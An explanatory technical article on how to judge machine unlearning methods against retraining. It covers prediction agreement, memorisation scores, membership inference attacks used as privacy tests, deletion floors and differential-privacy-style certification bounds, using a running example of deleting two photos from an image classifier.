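# Judging machine unlearning against retraining: prediction agreement and membership leakage

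## Background: deleting data from a trained model

Machine unlearning is a branch of machine learning concerned with changing a trained model so that chosen training data no longer influence it. The obvious method is to train a new model without those data. Retraining is slow, and for large models very expensive, so researchers look for faster and cheaper methods. These methods need checking because they may leave some of the data's influence in place. A simple check is to measure the model's accuracy on the deleted data. A more thorough check is to compare the model with one retrained without the data, looking at both their predictions and how much each reveals about which data were in the training set.

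Much of the early interest came from privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people a right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" on grounds including withdrawn consent and unlawful processing. The article does not mention models trained on the data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works for consistent application of the GDPR, wrote in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and that regulators have to judge case by case whether a model counts as anonymous.

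### How a record gets into the weights

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training starts from random weights and repeats one small step many times. The training program draws a batch of records, measures with a loss function how badly the current weights do on them, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the notation of Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, slightly simplified, the step is

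θ′ = θ − η · Σ ∇ℓ(f(x), y)

Here θ stands for the current weights and θ′ for the new ones, η is the learning rate, a small constant, and the sum runs over the records x in the batch with their labels y. The gradient ∇ℓ is the slope of the loss with respect to the weights.

A record enters this sum as a single term, but storing that term and subtracting it later would not remove the record's full effect. The next step computes its gradients at θ′, which the record has already changed, so the record also affects every later step, including steps on batches that do not contain it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) lists this among the main reasons why unlearning is hard. Small early differences can also grow. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a network on the same data in the same order and slightly altered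 one copy at a chosen moment. Altering a single weight early in training was enough to lead the copies to different solutions, while the same alteration later in training was not.

After training, the record has no separate place in the file of weights. Deleting its row from the database doesn't change that file and only keeps the record out of the next model. For this reason, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), *Machine Unlearning*, treats removing data from storage and removing its influence from the model as separate obligations.

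Cao and Yang coined the term "machine unlearning" in 2015, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. In their example, a colleague lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the television show *Jeopardy!*. The colleague deleted the search from his history, but news about the show kept arriving on his phone. Cao and Yang use "lineage" for everything a system derives from a piece of data, and they wanted systems to forget both the data and its lineage "completely and quickly". Forgetting is quick if it is faster than retraining, and complete if the system gives the same prediction as a retrained one for every possible input. They measured completeness as the percentage of test inputs on which the two systems agree. They reasoned that with full agreement, nobody could discover by feeding inputs to the system that the deleted data had ever been there. Researchers have since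 learned to test prediction agreement and membership leakage separately.

For some simple models, their method produces exactly the model that retraining would. A naive Bayes classifier, for example, works from counts, such as how many malicious programs in the training data contain a given feature. To forget a record, the method subtracts it from the counts and recomputes the probabilities. On a detector of malicious JavaScript, this took under a second, while retraining took more than a day. This exact update works only because the classifier fixes in advance which counts it needs. In gradient descent, each step depends on the earlier ones, so Cao and Yang proposed removing the record's contribution from the final state and resuming training from there. Bourtoule and colleagues object that for deep networks, which train over many steps, the result can drift arbitrarily far from what retraining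 would have given.

### Two photographs to delete

Suppose a company has to delete two of the photographs it used to train its image classifier. One is an ordinary photo of a cat, labelled "cat", and the training data contain many others like it. The other also shows a cat but was mislabelled "chair". *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses this second case to explain memorisation.

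| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | The training records that are to be deleted | The two photos |
| Retain set | The training records that remain after the deletion | All the other photos |
| Original model | The model trained on all the data, before any deletion | The classifier now in use |
| Retrained model | A model trained from scratch on the retain set only | A classifier that never saw either photo |
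| Unlearned model | The model that an unlearning method produces by changing the original model | The classifier in use after the company's update |

The retrained model would very probably still call the ordinary photo a cat, because the remaining cat photos teach it to, but nothing in the remaining data would lead it to call the other photo a chair. A successful deletion therefore keeps the first answer and changes the second. It removes only what the model would not know without having trained on these particular records. Triantafillou and colleagues prefer to call this "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept, such as everything the classifier has learned about cats. The literature uses "unlearning" for both.

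### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning produces a result with the same probability distribution as retraining, so full retraining is itself an exact method. The best-known exact method that needs less computation is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced. It organises the training in advance so that each record can influence only a small part of the system.

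The company would divide its photos at random into, say, 20 shards and train a separate model on each independently. Within a shard, it would add the photos to training in 50 slices, saving the model's weights before each new slice. All 20 models would vote on how to classify a new image. If the mislabelled photo is in slice 30 of shard 7, the company restores model 7 to the weights saved before that slice and resumes training without the photo. The other 19 models were not trained on it and can stay as they are.

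With these numbers, retraining after a single deletion is at most 510 times faster. Several deletions at once usually fall in several shards, so the speed-up shrinks fast. With 20 shards of 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues measured a 4.63-fold speed-up for eight deletions from a data set of purchases and a 2.45-fold speed-up for 18 deletions from a set of house-number photos, with accuracy falling by less than two percentage points. But on ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 classes, the speed-up for 39 deletions was only 1.36-fold, and the share of images whose correct label was among the model's top five predictions fell by 19.45 points because each model had too few examples per class to learn from. Starting from a model pretrained on other data reduced that drop to about two points.

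More shards reduce the computation needed for each deletion, but the survey *SoK* (2026) points out that they also mean more models to train and maintain. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) reports results on a small task, the Covertype data set, where going from 5 shards to 200 cut the time to retrain one shard from 3.4 seconds to 0.03 and lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.6%.

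SISA's guarantee is that its result matches a sharded system retrained without the deleted record, which is often less accurate than a single network trained on the whole retain set. The guarantee can fail when people choose what to delete in response to the models they have seen so far, and *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* describes a practical attack on SISA that uses such deletions. A more important limit for today's large models is that exact methods typically need a particular training procedure from the start. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that they therefore do not apply to foundation models already trained in the ordinary way.

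Approximate unlearning updates the original model with less compute than retraining and aims for a similar result. One common method reverses the training step on the forget set to raise the loss on those records, while ordinary training steps on the retain set preserve the model's other behavior. Some approximate methods are certified, meaning they have a proven bound on their distance from a retraining reference. The proofs usually need extra assumptions and added noise, which can hurt large models. According to *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (2026), uncertified methods have therefore become the default, although they usually have no theoretical limit on their gap to retraining and their results can change sharply with the settings.

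### One retain set, many retrained models

"The retrained model" is one of many possible models, because training is random. The initial weights are random numbers, and the program shuffles the data into a new order on each pass. Two engineers who retrain the company's classifier on the same retain set will get different weights and, on some images, different answers.

In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained the same network five times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, to measure how much the models differed. Accuracy was about 91.7% in every run, but any two models disagreed on about 8% of the test images. Starting all runs from the same initial weights reduced the disagreement to just under 6%, while fixing only the order of the data made almost no difference. With both fixed, the disagreement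 disappeared on standard processors (CPUs). On the graphics processors (GPUs) that engineers normally use for training, 3.7% remained because the hardware does not repeat its calculations identically.

Training involves random choices, so two models retrained on the same data can differ. If an unlearned model differs from one retrained model on 5% of images, the difference may be a trace of the forget set or just ordinary variation between runs. Comparing weights does not settle the question because, as Bourtoule and colleagues observe, different weights do not imply different training data. Cao and Yang had already recognized this difficulty and counted unlearning as complete if the system agreed with any one of the possible retrained systems. A later, stricter standard requires unlearning to produce the same distribution of models as retraining does over all random choices, or one close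 to it. Closeness is measured by (ε, δ)-indistinguishability, a bound borrowed from differential privacy on how well any test can tell two random outcomes apart.

### Guessing who was in the training data

A person who asks for deletion may care less about the classifier's answers than about whether anyone can find out that their record was ever used. If the training data came from the patients of one clinic, membership alone gives away something private. A membership inference attack is a test that guesses from a model's behaviour whether a record was in its training data. Carlini and colleagues define it through a game between a challenger and an adversary:

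1. The challenger draws a training set and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger tosses a coin. On one side, the challenger picks a record from the training set; on the other, a fresh record from the same source that the model has never seen.
3. The adversary receives the record with its label, may query the model and may draw further data from the same source.
4. The adversary guesses which side the coin landed on.

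In the simplest attack, the adversary guesses "member" whenever the model's loss on a record is below some threshold, because training lowers the loss on training records. The attack's true-positive rate is the share of members it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of unseen records it flags. Raising the threshold raises both rates.

An attack's average accuracy can overstate or understate how much a model leaks about membership. Carlini and colleagues found that the loss attack was right 60% of the time on a CIFAR-10 classifier. But among the 1% of records with the lowest loss, where the attack was most confident of membership, it was right only 48% of the time, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it identified no members. Conversely, an attack that identifies one member in a thousand with certainty and guesses at random on the rest has an average accuracy barely above one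 half, yet it fully reveals that those few people's records were in the training data. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. When evaluators apply the attack to an unlearned model, the deleted records take the place of the members, and the true-positive rate becomes the share of deleted records that the attack identifies while mislabeling very few unseen records as deleted.

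The loss attack can detect the company's mislabelled photo but may not work on the ordinary one. Suppose the original classifier gives the mislabelled photo's label, "chair", a probability of 0.9. The usual loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, is then about 0.1. A classifier that never saw the photo might give "chair" a probability of 0.01, for a loss of about 4.6, and almost any threshold between these losses separates the two classifiers. For the ordinary photo, both classifiers may well give "cat" a probability of about 0.95. The attack then flags the photo whether or not it was in the training data, so an evaluator needs a stronger test to detect any remaining trace of it, one that accounts for how easy each record is to classify without having trained on it.

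## Why accuracy on the deleted data is a poor test

### The early scorecard

Once the company has updated its classifier, the easiest check is to show it the two deleted photos again and see whether it still gives the labels from training. Researchers did much the same when they began to test unlearning on deep networks. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, reported a network's error rate on the forget set, the retain set and separate test data. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, reviewed the measures in earlier work and settled on a scorecard that also had running time and a membership inference attack. Leaving the attack aside, evaluators usually read the numbers like this:

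- Accuracy on the forget set measured forgetting. If the model could no longer classify the deleted records, evaluators concluded that their influence was gone.
- Accuracy on the retain set showed whether the update had damaged what the model learned from the other records.
- Accuracy on test data showed whether the model still worked on new inputs.
- Running time showed whether the method was worth using instead of retraining. On CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues found that fine-tuning, which simply continues training on the retain set, took 6% of the time of retraining. A method that adds scaled noise to the weights took 90%, which leaves little reason to use it.

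Lower accuracy on the forget set is not always better, although many evaluators assume it is. *OFMU* (2025) still treats lower as better in its CIFAR experiments, and *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) expects an effective method to reduce this accuracy substantially. That expectation is sound for the experiments in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, which delete whole classes. If the company deleted every cat photo, a retrained classifier would never learn to answer "cat" and would get all of those photos wrong. Golatkar and colleagues measured a 100% error rate for networks retrained without a class, and *Synthetic Forgetting without Access* (2025) also reports zero accuracy after such retraining. Deleting individual records is different, because the rest of their class stays in the training data.

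### What a retrained model still gets right

Golatkar and colleagues also deleted just 100 images from one class and retrained. The retrained network misclassified 19.3% of the deleted images on CIFAR-10 and 15.3% on a set of celebrity faces, because it generalised from the remaining data. An unlearning method that drives the error to 100% therefore makes the network err far more often than retraining would.

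When the forget set is a random sample, the retrained model's accuracy on it is easy to predict. The model has trained on neither the deleted records nor the test data, so it should do about equally well on both. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) deleted 5,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images at random. Their retrained model scored 86.32% on the deleted images and 85.91% on the test data.

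Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues compared this model with several unlearning methods, each of which resets up to 30% of the weights and retrains those weights on the retain set. The baseline picks the weights that matter most for the forget set. The difference method subtracts each weight's importance for the retain set from its importance for the forget set, and the ratio method divides the forget-set importance by the retain-set importance. The accuracies of the unlearned models below are calculated from the gaps they report.

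| Model | Forget set | Retain set | Test data | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% | 89.87% | 7:46 |
| Retrained | 86.32% | 100% | 85.91% | 4:46 |
| Baseline | 83.62% | 99.51% | 83.33% | 2:57 |
| Difference | 85.76% | 99.89% | 85.27% | 2:59 |
| Ratio | 90.18% | 99.99% | 87.07% | 3:00 |

The difference method comes closest to the retrained model, while the baseline has forgotten too much and the ratio method too little. If lower accuracy on the forget set were better, the baseline would rank first. Forgetting too much reduces quality, and unusually poor results on the deleted records can also help an attacker pick them out. The original model trained for 50 passes over the data and the retrained one for only 35, which may explain part of the retrained model's lower test accuracy.

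Zero accuracy is also easy to reach without removing anything. When Golatkar and colleagues deleted a class's output from the network's final layer, the network failed on all 100 deleted images because it could no longer predict their class, but every earlier layer was unchanged. Evaluators often score language models by how closely their answers to questions about the deleted text match a reference answer. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, point out that a model can bring this score close to zero simply by refusing to answer, while a retrained model may still give partly correct answers.

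Some newer work therefore reports the gap between the unlearned and the retrained model. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) uses the absolute difference between their accuracies on the forget set as its main measure. This makes the retrained model the target, but it still averages over records. Of the company's two photos, the retrained classifier matches the training label only on the ordinary one, so its accuracy is 50%. An unlearned classifier that misread the ordinary photo and still answered "chair" for the other would also score 50%. The gap would be zero even though the unlearned classifier failed to match the retrained one on either photo.

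### Which answers should change

To avoid this, the evaluator needs to know how much the model's answer on each record depends on having trained on it. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed a score for this. For a training procedure A, a training set S and a record i with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, the memorisation score is

mem(A, S, i) = Pr_{h∼A(S)}[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ] − Pr_{h∼A(S∖i)}[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

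Here h is a trained model, S∖i is the training set without record i, and the probabilities are over the random choices in training. The label yᵢ is the one given in the training data, even if it is wrong.

Suppose the company trains 100 classifiers with the ordinary photo and 100 without it. If 99 of the first group and 98 of the second answer "cat", the score is 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01, so a correct deletion should rarely change the answer. Suppose it repeats this with the mislabelled photo, and 96 of the 100 classifiers trained with the photo answer "chair", but only one of the 100 trained without it does. The score is 0.96 − 0.01 = 0.95, so a correct deletion should nearly always change the answer.

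Feldman suggests 0.5 as a possible threshold for calling a label memorised. He notes that the average score over a training set equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy. The original model in the table above has a gap of about ten percentage points, which implies an average score of about 0.1. For most training images, a model retrained without that image would therefore still give the same answer.

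Computing the scores directly for 50,000 records would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated them with thousands. They trained each network on a random 70% of the data and, for each record, compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images scored at least 0.3. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images scored above 0.25. Images with scores near zero were typical of their class, while those with scores near one were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled.

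Memorised records can affect a model's answers on other inputs too. A classifier may have only one training photo from which to learn a rare kind of cat, so deleting that photo also affects its answers on new photos of such cats. Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100 in which one memorised training image strongly affected the answer on one test image. Training without the memorised images in these pairs lowered accuracy on the paired test images from 72% to 45%, and on the whole test set from 76.1% to 73.5%. A faithful deletion can therefore reduce test accuracy, so the right target for test accuracy, as for accuracy on the forget set, is the retrained model's value.

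A network may have stored something specific about a record even if the record's score is low. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes two very similar images unlike anything else in the data. The network may memorise both, but each gets a low score because the network can learn its label from the other. If the company deletes one of them, the low score is still accurate, since a retrained model would give the same answer. If it deletes both, their separate scores are misleading, and the evaluator has to compare models trained with and without the pair.

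### The loss that retraining leaves

The memorisation score counts right and wrong answers, so it does not apply directly to models that predict a quantity. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, work with the loss instead. They define the deletion floor of a record as the expected loss on it after retraining:

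Φ = E_{θ∼Q}[ℓ(f_θ(x_f), y_f)]

In this formula, x_f and y_f are the deleted record's input and label, f_θ is the model with weights θ, and Q is the distribution of models that retraining produces. With the probabilities assumed earlier for the company's classifier, the floor is about 0.05 for the ordinary photo and 4.6 for the mislabelled one. A loss of 0.05 after unlearning would therefore be right for the first photo but a clear failure for the second. The term "floor" is slightly misleading, because an unlearned model's loss can be lower. But if the model meets the formal standard of retraining equivalence, a theorem limits how far its expected loss can be from the floor in either direction.

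Similar records in the retain set are one reason for a low floor. Let x_r and y_r be the input and label of such a record. For a model f that predicts a number, the error on the deleted record is at most

|f(x_r) − y_r| + |f(x_f) − f(x_r)| + |y_r − y_f|

If a similar record has a label close to the deleted record's, and the retrained model fits that similar record well and gives similar predictions for the two inputs, then the model must also do well on the deleted record.

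Polat and colleagues tested the effect of similar records on artificial data with 90 families of near-identical records and 160 isolated ones. They deleted one family member, retrained, and divided the loss on the deleted record by the original model's average test loss. The median ratio over 300 data sets was 0.326 when the deleted record had been the only member of its family, and 0.041, about eight times lower, when one relative remained. Further relatives lowered the ratio much less, to a median of 0.020 with 15 remaining. All families grew together, so larger families also meant more training data. Isolated records kept higher losses throughout, which suggests that the relatives caused much of the drop.

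#### A low floor can go with a large change

It is tempting to conclude that if the retrained model predicts a record well, the record had little influence. Ridge regression shows why this does not follow. It predicts a value as a weighted sum of features and chooses the weights w to minimise ‖Aw − y‖²/n + λ‖w‖², where the rows of A hold the features of the n records, y holds their true values and λ sets a penalty on large weights. The effect of deleting a record then has an exact formula, so nobody has to retrain to find it. For a record with features aᵢ and value yᵢ, let

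M = AᵀA + (n − 1)λI,  ψ = M⁻¹Aᵀy,  hᵢ = aᵢᵀM⁻¹aᵢ

The weights ψ fit all the data but use the penalty that applies after the deletion. The number hᵢ, the record's leverage, lies between zero and one and measures how strongly the record pulls the fit towards itself. The retrained model's error on the deleted record is

r₋ᵢ = (aᵢᵀψ − yᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ)

and, with squared error as the loss, the floor is r₋ᵢ². The change in the prediction when the record is deleted is

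λaᵢᵀM⁻¹w + hᵢ(aᵢᵀψ − yᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ)

where w are the original model's weights. The first term comes from the slight change in the penalty and the second from removing the record.

Without the penalty term, a record with a fitted error of 0.1 and a leverage of 0.5 has an error of 0.2 after deletion, so its floor is 0.04 and its prediction has moved by 0.1. For a second record, with a fitted error of 0.3 and a leverage of 0.05, the error rises to about 0.316. Its floor is about 0.10, but its prediction has moved by less than 0.02. The retrained model predicts the first record better, even though that record had more influence on the original model.

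Polat and colleagues found the same combination in data from the Materials Project, a database of materials and their properties. They used 44,344 crystal structures and predicted each one's formation energy, the energy released or absorbed when a material forms from its elements. They compared two ridge models on the same 200 deletions, one with 2,048 features and one with 8,192 features and a weaker penalty. The larger model had the lower floor on 132 deletions and the larger prediction change on 172. Its median floor, in squared electronvolts per atom, was 0.0118, compared with 0.0324 for the smaller model, but its median prediction change was about three times as large.

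The larger model had both the lower floor and the larger change on 104 deletions, the smallest overlap possible with counts of 132 and 172 out of 200. A lower floor can therefore occur with a larger change, but this result is no evidence that one tends to bring the other. The two models also differ in features and penalty, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

Polat and colleagues tested approximate methods on the smaller model, using the same 200 deletions. Gradient ascent, which deliberately raises the loss on the deleted record, gave a median of 3.08 times the floor and increased the test error by 8.3%. Leaving the original model unchanged gave a median of 0.93 times the floor. Gradient ascent would rank first if methods were scored on how high their loss was on deleted data, although leaving the model unchanged came much closer to retraining. The methods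 were not tuned against each other, so these figures are little evidence of how good gradient ascent could be. They do show why an evaluation should include the unchanged model as a control, since an unlearning method deserves little credit for being close to the retrained model if the original was already close.

### Deleting records or deleting a concept

So far the target has been a model retrained without the forget set, but that target suits only some goals. Suppose the company wants its classifier to stop recognising cats altogether and supplies the same two photos as examples of what to remove. A classifier retrained without those photos would still recognise cats, so matching it would not achieve what the company wants.

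Triantafillou and colleagues define untraining and unlearning by the reference model each should match. Let D be all the training data, S the forget set and S_full every training record that shows the concept or behaviour to be removed. Untraining aims for the distribution of models produced by training on D∖S. Unlearning, in their sense, aims for the distribution produced by training on D∖S_full. The unlearning method receives only the examples in S, so it has to generalise from them, much as learning generalises from a training set. If S already contains every example of the concept, the two tasks are the same.

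Untraining and unlearning differ most for records with low memorisation scores. If these records also have little influence on other predictions, untraining them barely changes the model, while unlearning the concept behind them may require a large change.

Retraining without the forget set is the right reference when the goal is to remove the influence of particular records, most clearly when a person asks for their data to be deleted. Triantafillou and colleagues also include removing known mislabelled or outdated records, and specific copyrighted texts that a model might reproduce. Retraining is the wrong reference for removing dangerous knowledge, an artistic style or a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off), because the forget set is then normally only a sample of what should be removed.

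When training data is corrupted, engineers can judge unlearning against a model retrained without the bad records only if they have found all of them. If they have found only some, the retrained model will still learn from the rest. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in which methods built for the first case failed badly in the second. The right test also depends on why the data is being removed. A membership inference attack on the forget set suits a privacy request, but a model can pass it and still have the dangerous knowledge that its developer wanted to remove.

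The reference for removing a concept is often hard to build. It may be impossible to list every record in S_full, and for large language models the examples supplied may not come from the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues also exclude general abilities such as detecting edges in images, which a model may learn from so many different records that there is no natural subset to leave out. For such goals, the definition specifies what would count as success, but the evaluator has no model to compare with.

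#### Objections to the distinction

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the existing distinction between "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning" is not enough, because the terms do not make clear whether they describe a method's input or its result. Given the same few records, a method may change nothing, remove only the influence of those records or remove a whole concept, and "data unlearning" could refer to any of these. Naming the reference model specifies which result counts as success.

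Another objection is that new terms are unnecessary if each paper states its own problem clearly. Proponents of shared definitions concede that getting a large field to agree on them is hard, but argue that they would make results easier to compare and help researchers choose suitable methods and tests. The objection has some force, since a paper that names its reference model removes most of the ambiguity, whatever term it uses.

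Agreement on terminology seems a long way off. Yoon and colleagues also want to separate deleting specified data from other goals, but they would reserve "machine unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call "untraining". They would accept a broad term with qualifiers if each qualifier came with a stated guarantee and reference model.

Yoon and colleagues also show that deleting records can require removing general abilities the model learned from them. Suppose a developer trained a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission and must now delete them. If those solutions made the model better at mathematics in general, a model retrained without them would lack that improvement, so a faithful deletion must remove it too. A method that keeps the improvement may be useful, but it does not match retraining. Checking only whether the model still reproduces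 the solutions would not detect the remaining improvement, so Yoon and colleagues recommend also testing the model on new problems.

They also consider the objection that a retrained model may not behave as the people asking for deletion want. It may still state a deleted fact because other documents in the retain set contain it, or make up an answer because it has lost the evidence for the true one. They reply that deletion doesn't guarantee that the model will withhold the fact or answer correctly. If the company wants a model that never gives a particular answer, whatever the remaining data support, it needs a rule about outputs and a test of whether the model follows it.

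## The formal standard: the same distribution as retraining

When the goal is to delete particular records, the target is the whole distribution of models that retraining could produce. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, turned this target into a definition for deleting a single record. Its form comes from differential privacy, which limits how much the result of a computation can depend on any one person's data. Triantafillou and colleagues state the version for a whole forget set. An unlearning method U meets it if, for every training set D, every forget set S and every set R of possible models,

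Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Here A is the training algorithm, so A(D) is the original model and A(D∖S) is a retrained one. U starts from the original model and may also use S and D. The probabilities are over all the random choices in training and unlearning. R can be any collection of models, such as all models that classify the company's mislabelled photo as "chair". The number ε ≥ 0 limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. If both are zero, the two distributions are identical and the method is exact.

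The second inequality rules out forgetting too much. Suppose 1% of retrained classifiers call the mislabelled photo "chair", and the company's method matches retraining except that it never produces such a classifier. The first inequality then holds with an ε of only about 0.01. The second fails for every ε unless δ is at least 0.01. It should fail, because anyone who sees the answer "chair" can be sure the model came from retraining.

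### Which algorithm serves as the reference

In these inequalities, the same algorithm A produces both the original model and the reference. In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) require only that the inequalities hold when A(D∖S) is replaced by the output of some algorithm Ā that uses the retain set alone. They usually choose an Ā that retrains and then runs the unlearning method with nothing to delete. This suits methods that add noise, because the reference then contains the same noise.

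When the reference can be chosen freely, the unlearned model's accuracy and predictions may be nothing like those of an ordinarily retrained model. If the company replaced its classifier with random weights, it would meet this version of the standard with ε = δ = 0, because an Ā that also outputs random weights has never seen the forget set. The guarantee about the deleted records still holds, since the unlearned model can reveal little about them beyond what the retain set already reveals.

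Fixing the reference to A does not guarantee a useful model either. Mu and Klabjan (2024) point out in *Rewind-to-Delete* that the definition holds if training and unlearning both draw their weights at random from the same Gaussian distribution. Developers must therefore show separately that their models are accurate.

The reference Ā can be chosen freely, but the same Ā has to work for every training set and every forget set. Nobody can therefore look at the deleted record first and then choose a reference that imitates its effect.

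### A limit on every test

Suppose someone receives one model and has to decide whether it is unlearned or retrained. Let R be the set of models that their test flags as unlearned. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of unlearned models it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of retrained models it flags by mistake. The first inequality then becomes

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Applying the second inequality to the models that the test does not flag gives another limit, TPR ≤ 1 − e^−ε(1 − FPR − δ). Whichever limit is lower applies. With δ = 0, the highest possible true-positive rates are:

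| ε | At a 1% false-positive rate | At a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 14.8% |

At ε = 0.1, even the best test does barely better than flagging models at random. At ε = 5, the factor e^ε is about 148, so at a false-positive rate of 1% the first limit exceeds 100% and only the second applies. A test could correctly flag 993 of every 1,000 unlearned models while wrongly flagging 10 of every 1,000 retrained ones, and the method would still satisfy the definition. Some protection remains at much lower false-positive rates. A large ε is a weak guarantee, but the method may do better than it guarantees. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) uses attacks to find lower bounds on ε.

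The same limits apply to a membership inference attack on one deleted photo. The true-positive rate is how often the attack flags the photo in models trained on it and then made to unlearn it, and the false-positive rate is how often it flags the photo in models retrained without it. In practice, the company may have deleted other photos too, so the attacker faces an unlearned model whether or not this photo was in the training data. Both kinds of unlearned model are within ε of the same retrained models. Sarmasarkar and colleagues show that, with δ = 0, the bound between the two kinds is therefore 2ε. For ε = 1 and a 1% false-positive rate, this raises the limit on the true-positive rate from 2.7% to 7.4%.

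### From weights to outputs, but not back

A bound on the weights is also a bound on anything that people can compute from them. Let g(θ) be some result computed from the weights θ, such as the model's answers to a million images or the verdict of a membership inference attack. Write θᵤ for the unlearned weights and θᵣ for the retrained ones. For any set T of results, let R contain all the weights for which g(θ) falls in T. Then

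Pr[g(θᵤ) ∈ T] = Pr[θᵤ ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[θᵣ ∈ R] + δ = e^ε · Pr[g(θᵣ) ∈ T] + δ

The same steps work with θᵤ and θᵣ exchanged. If g is random, the argument holds for each outcome of its random choices and therefore on average. This is the post-processing property of differential privacy. If an unlearning method's weight distribution matches that of retraining, its output distribution does too, and an attacker learns little more about the deleted records from the released model than from a retrained one. An unlearned classifier can still give different answers from a particular retrained one, since retrained classifiers also give different answers from one another.

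Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, tested exact deletion on 256 small ridge regression models that overfitted their data, so that there was membership information to leak. After they deleted a random 10% of each model's data, a strong membership inference attack did no better than chance on either the resulting models or retrained ones. The proof covers an attacker who sees only the released model, not one who also kept a copy of the original and so has information that is not in θ.

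The implications do not run the other way, as some small examples show:

- **Matching outputs do not imply matching weights.** Suppose a network computes 2a(x) + 0·b(x), where b is a hidden unit that responds only to the deleted photo. It gives the same output on every input as a retrained network that computes 2a(x) and has no such unit, but anyone who can read its weights will find b. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that this is always possible. For any model, there is another with identical outputs that also holds all the original model's features behind zero weights.
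- **Low leakage does not imply matching outputs.** A classifier that answers "cat" to every image reveals nothing about the deleted photos, but it disagrees with a retrained classifier on nearly everything except cats.
- **Matching on each image does not imply matching on all of them together.** Suppose half of the retrained classifiers call two new photos both "cat" and the other half call them both "dog". The unlearned classifiers always call one "cat" and the other "dog", with the order decided at random. On either photo alone, both groups answer "cat" half the time. A test that looks at the two answers together separates the groups every time.

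### How far the loss on a deleted record can move

Since losses are outputs too, the definition limits how much a method can change the loss on a deleted record. Polat and colleagues work out the exact limits. Let P be the distribution of unlearned models and Q that of retrained ones, and let h be the loss on the record, which must lie between 0 and some maximum B. If Φ is the deletion floor, the expected loss under Q, then

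max{0, e^−ε(Φ − δB), B − e^ε(B − Φ) − δB} ≤ E_P[h] ≤ min{B, e^ε Φ + δB, B − e^−ε(B − Φ − δB)}

The proof uses the fact that, for a loss h between 0 and B, the expected loss E_P[h] is the integral of P(h > t) over t from 0 to B. The definition bounds each of these probabilities by e^ε Q(h > t) + δ, so integrating bounds E_P[h] by e^ε Φ + δB. The other bounds follow from exchanging P and Q and from applying the same argument to B − h. Polat and colleagues also show that the bounds cannot be tightened, because for any given ε, δ, B and Φ some distributions reach them.

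Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, δ is zero and the floor is 0.1. Raising the expected loss to 0.5 multiplies it by five, so ε must be at least log 5, or about 1.61. With ε = 1, the expected loss must stay between about 0.04 and 0.27. A method that deliberately drives up the loss on deleted records may therefore be unable to satisfy a small ε.

An evaluator can also use the theorem to detect a method that has done too little. The usual classification loss has no maximum, so the evaluator first has to cap it. With a cap of 5 and ε = 1, the company's mislabelled photo, with its floor of 4.6, must have an expected loss of at least 3.9 after unlearning. The original classifier's loss of 0.1 is far below that. For the ordinary photo, with a floor of 0.05, anything from about 0.02 to 0.14 is allowed, so an unchanged classifier might well pass. A loss inside the range is necessary for the guarantee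 but does not prove it, because a test could examine many things besides the loss on one record.

### How certified methods earn a bound

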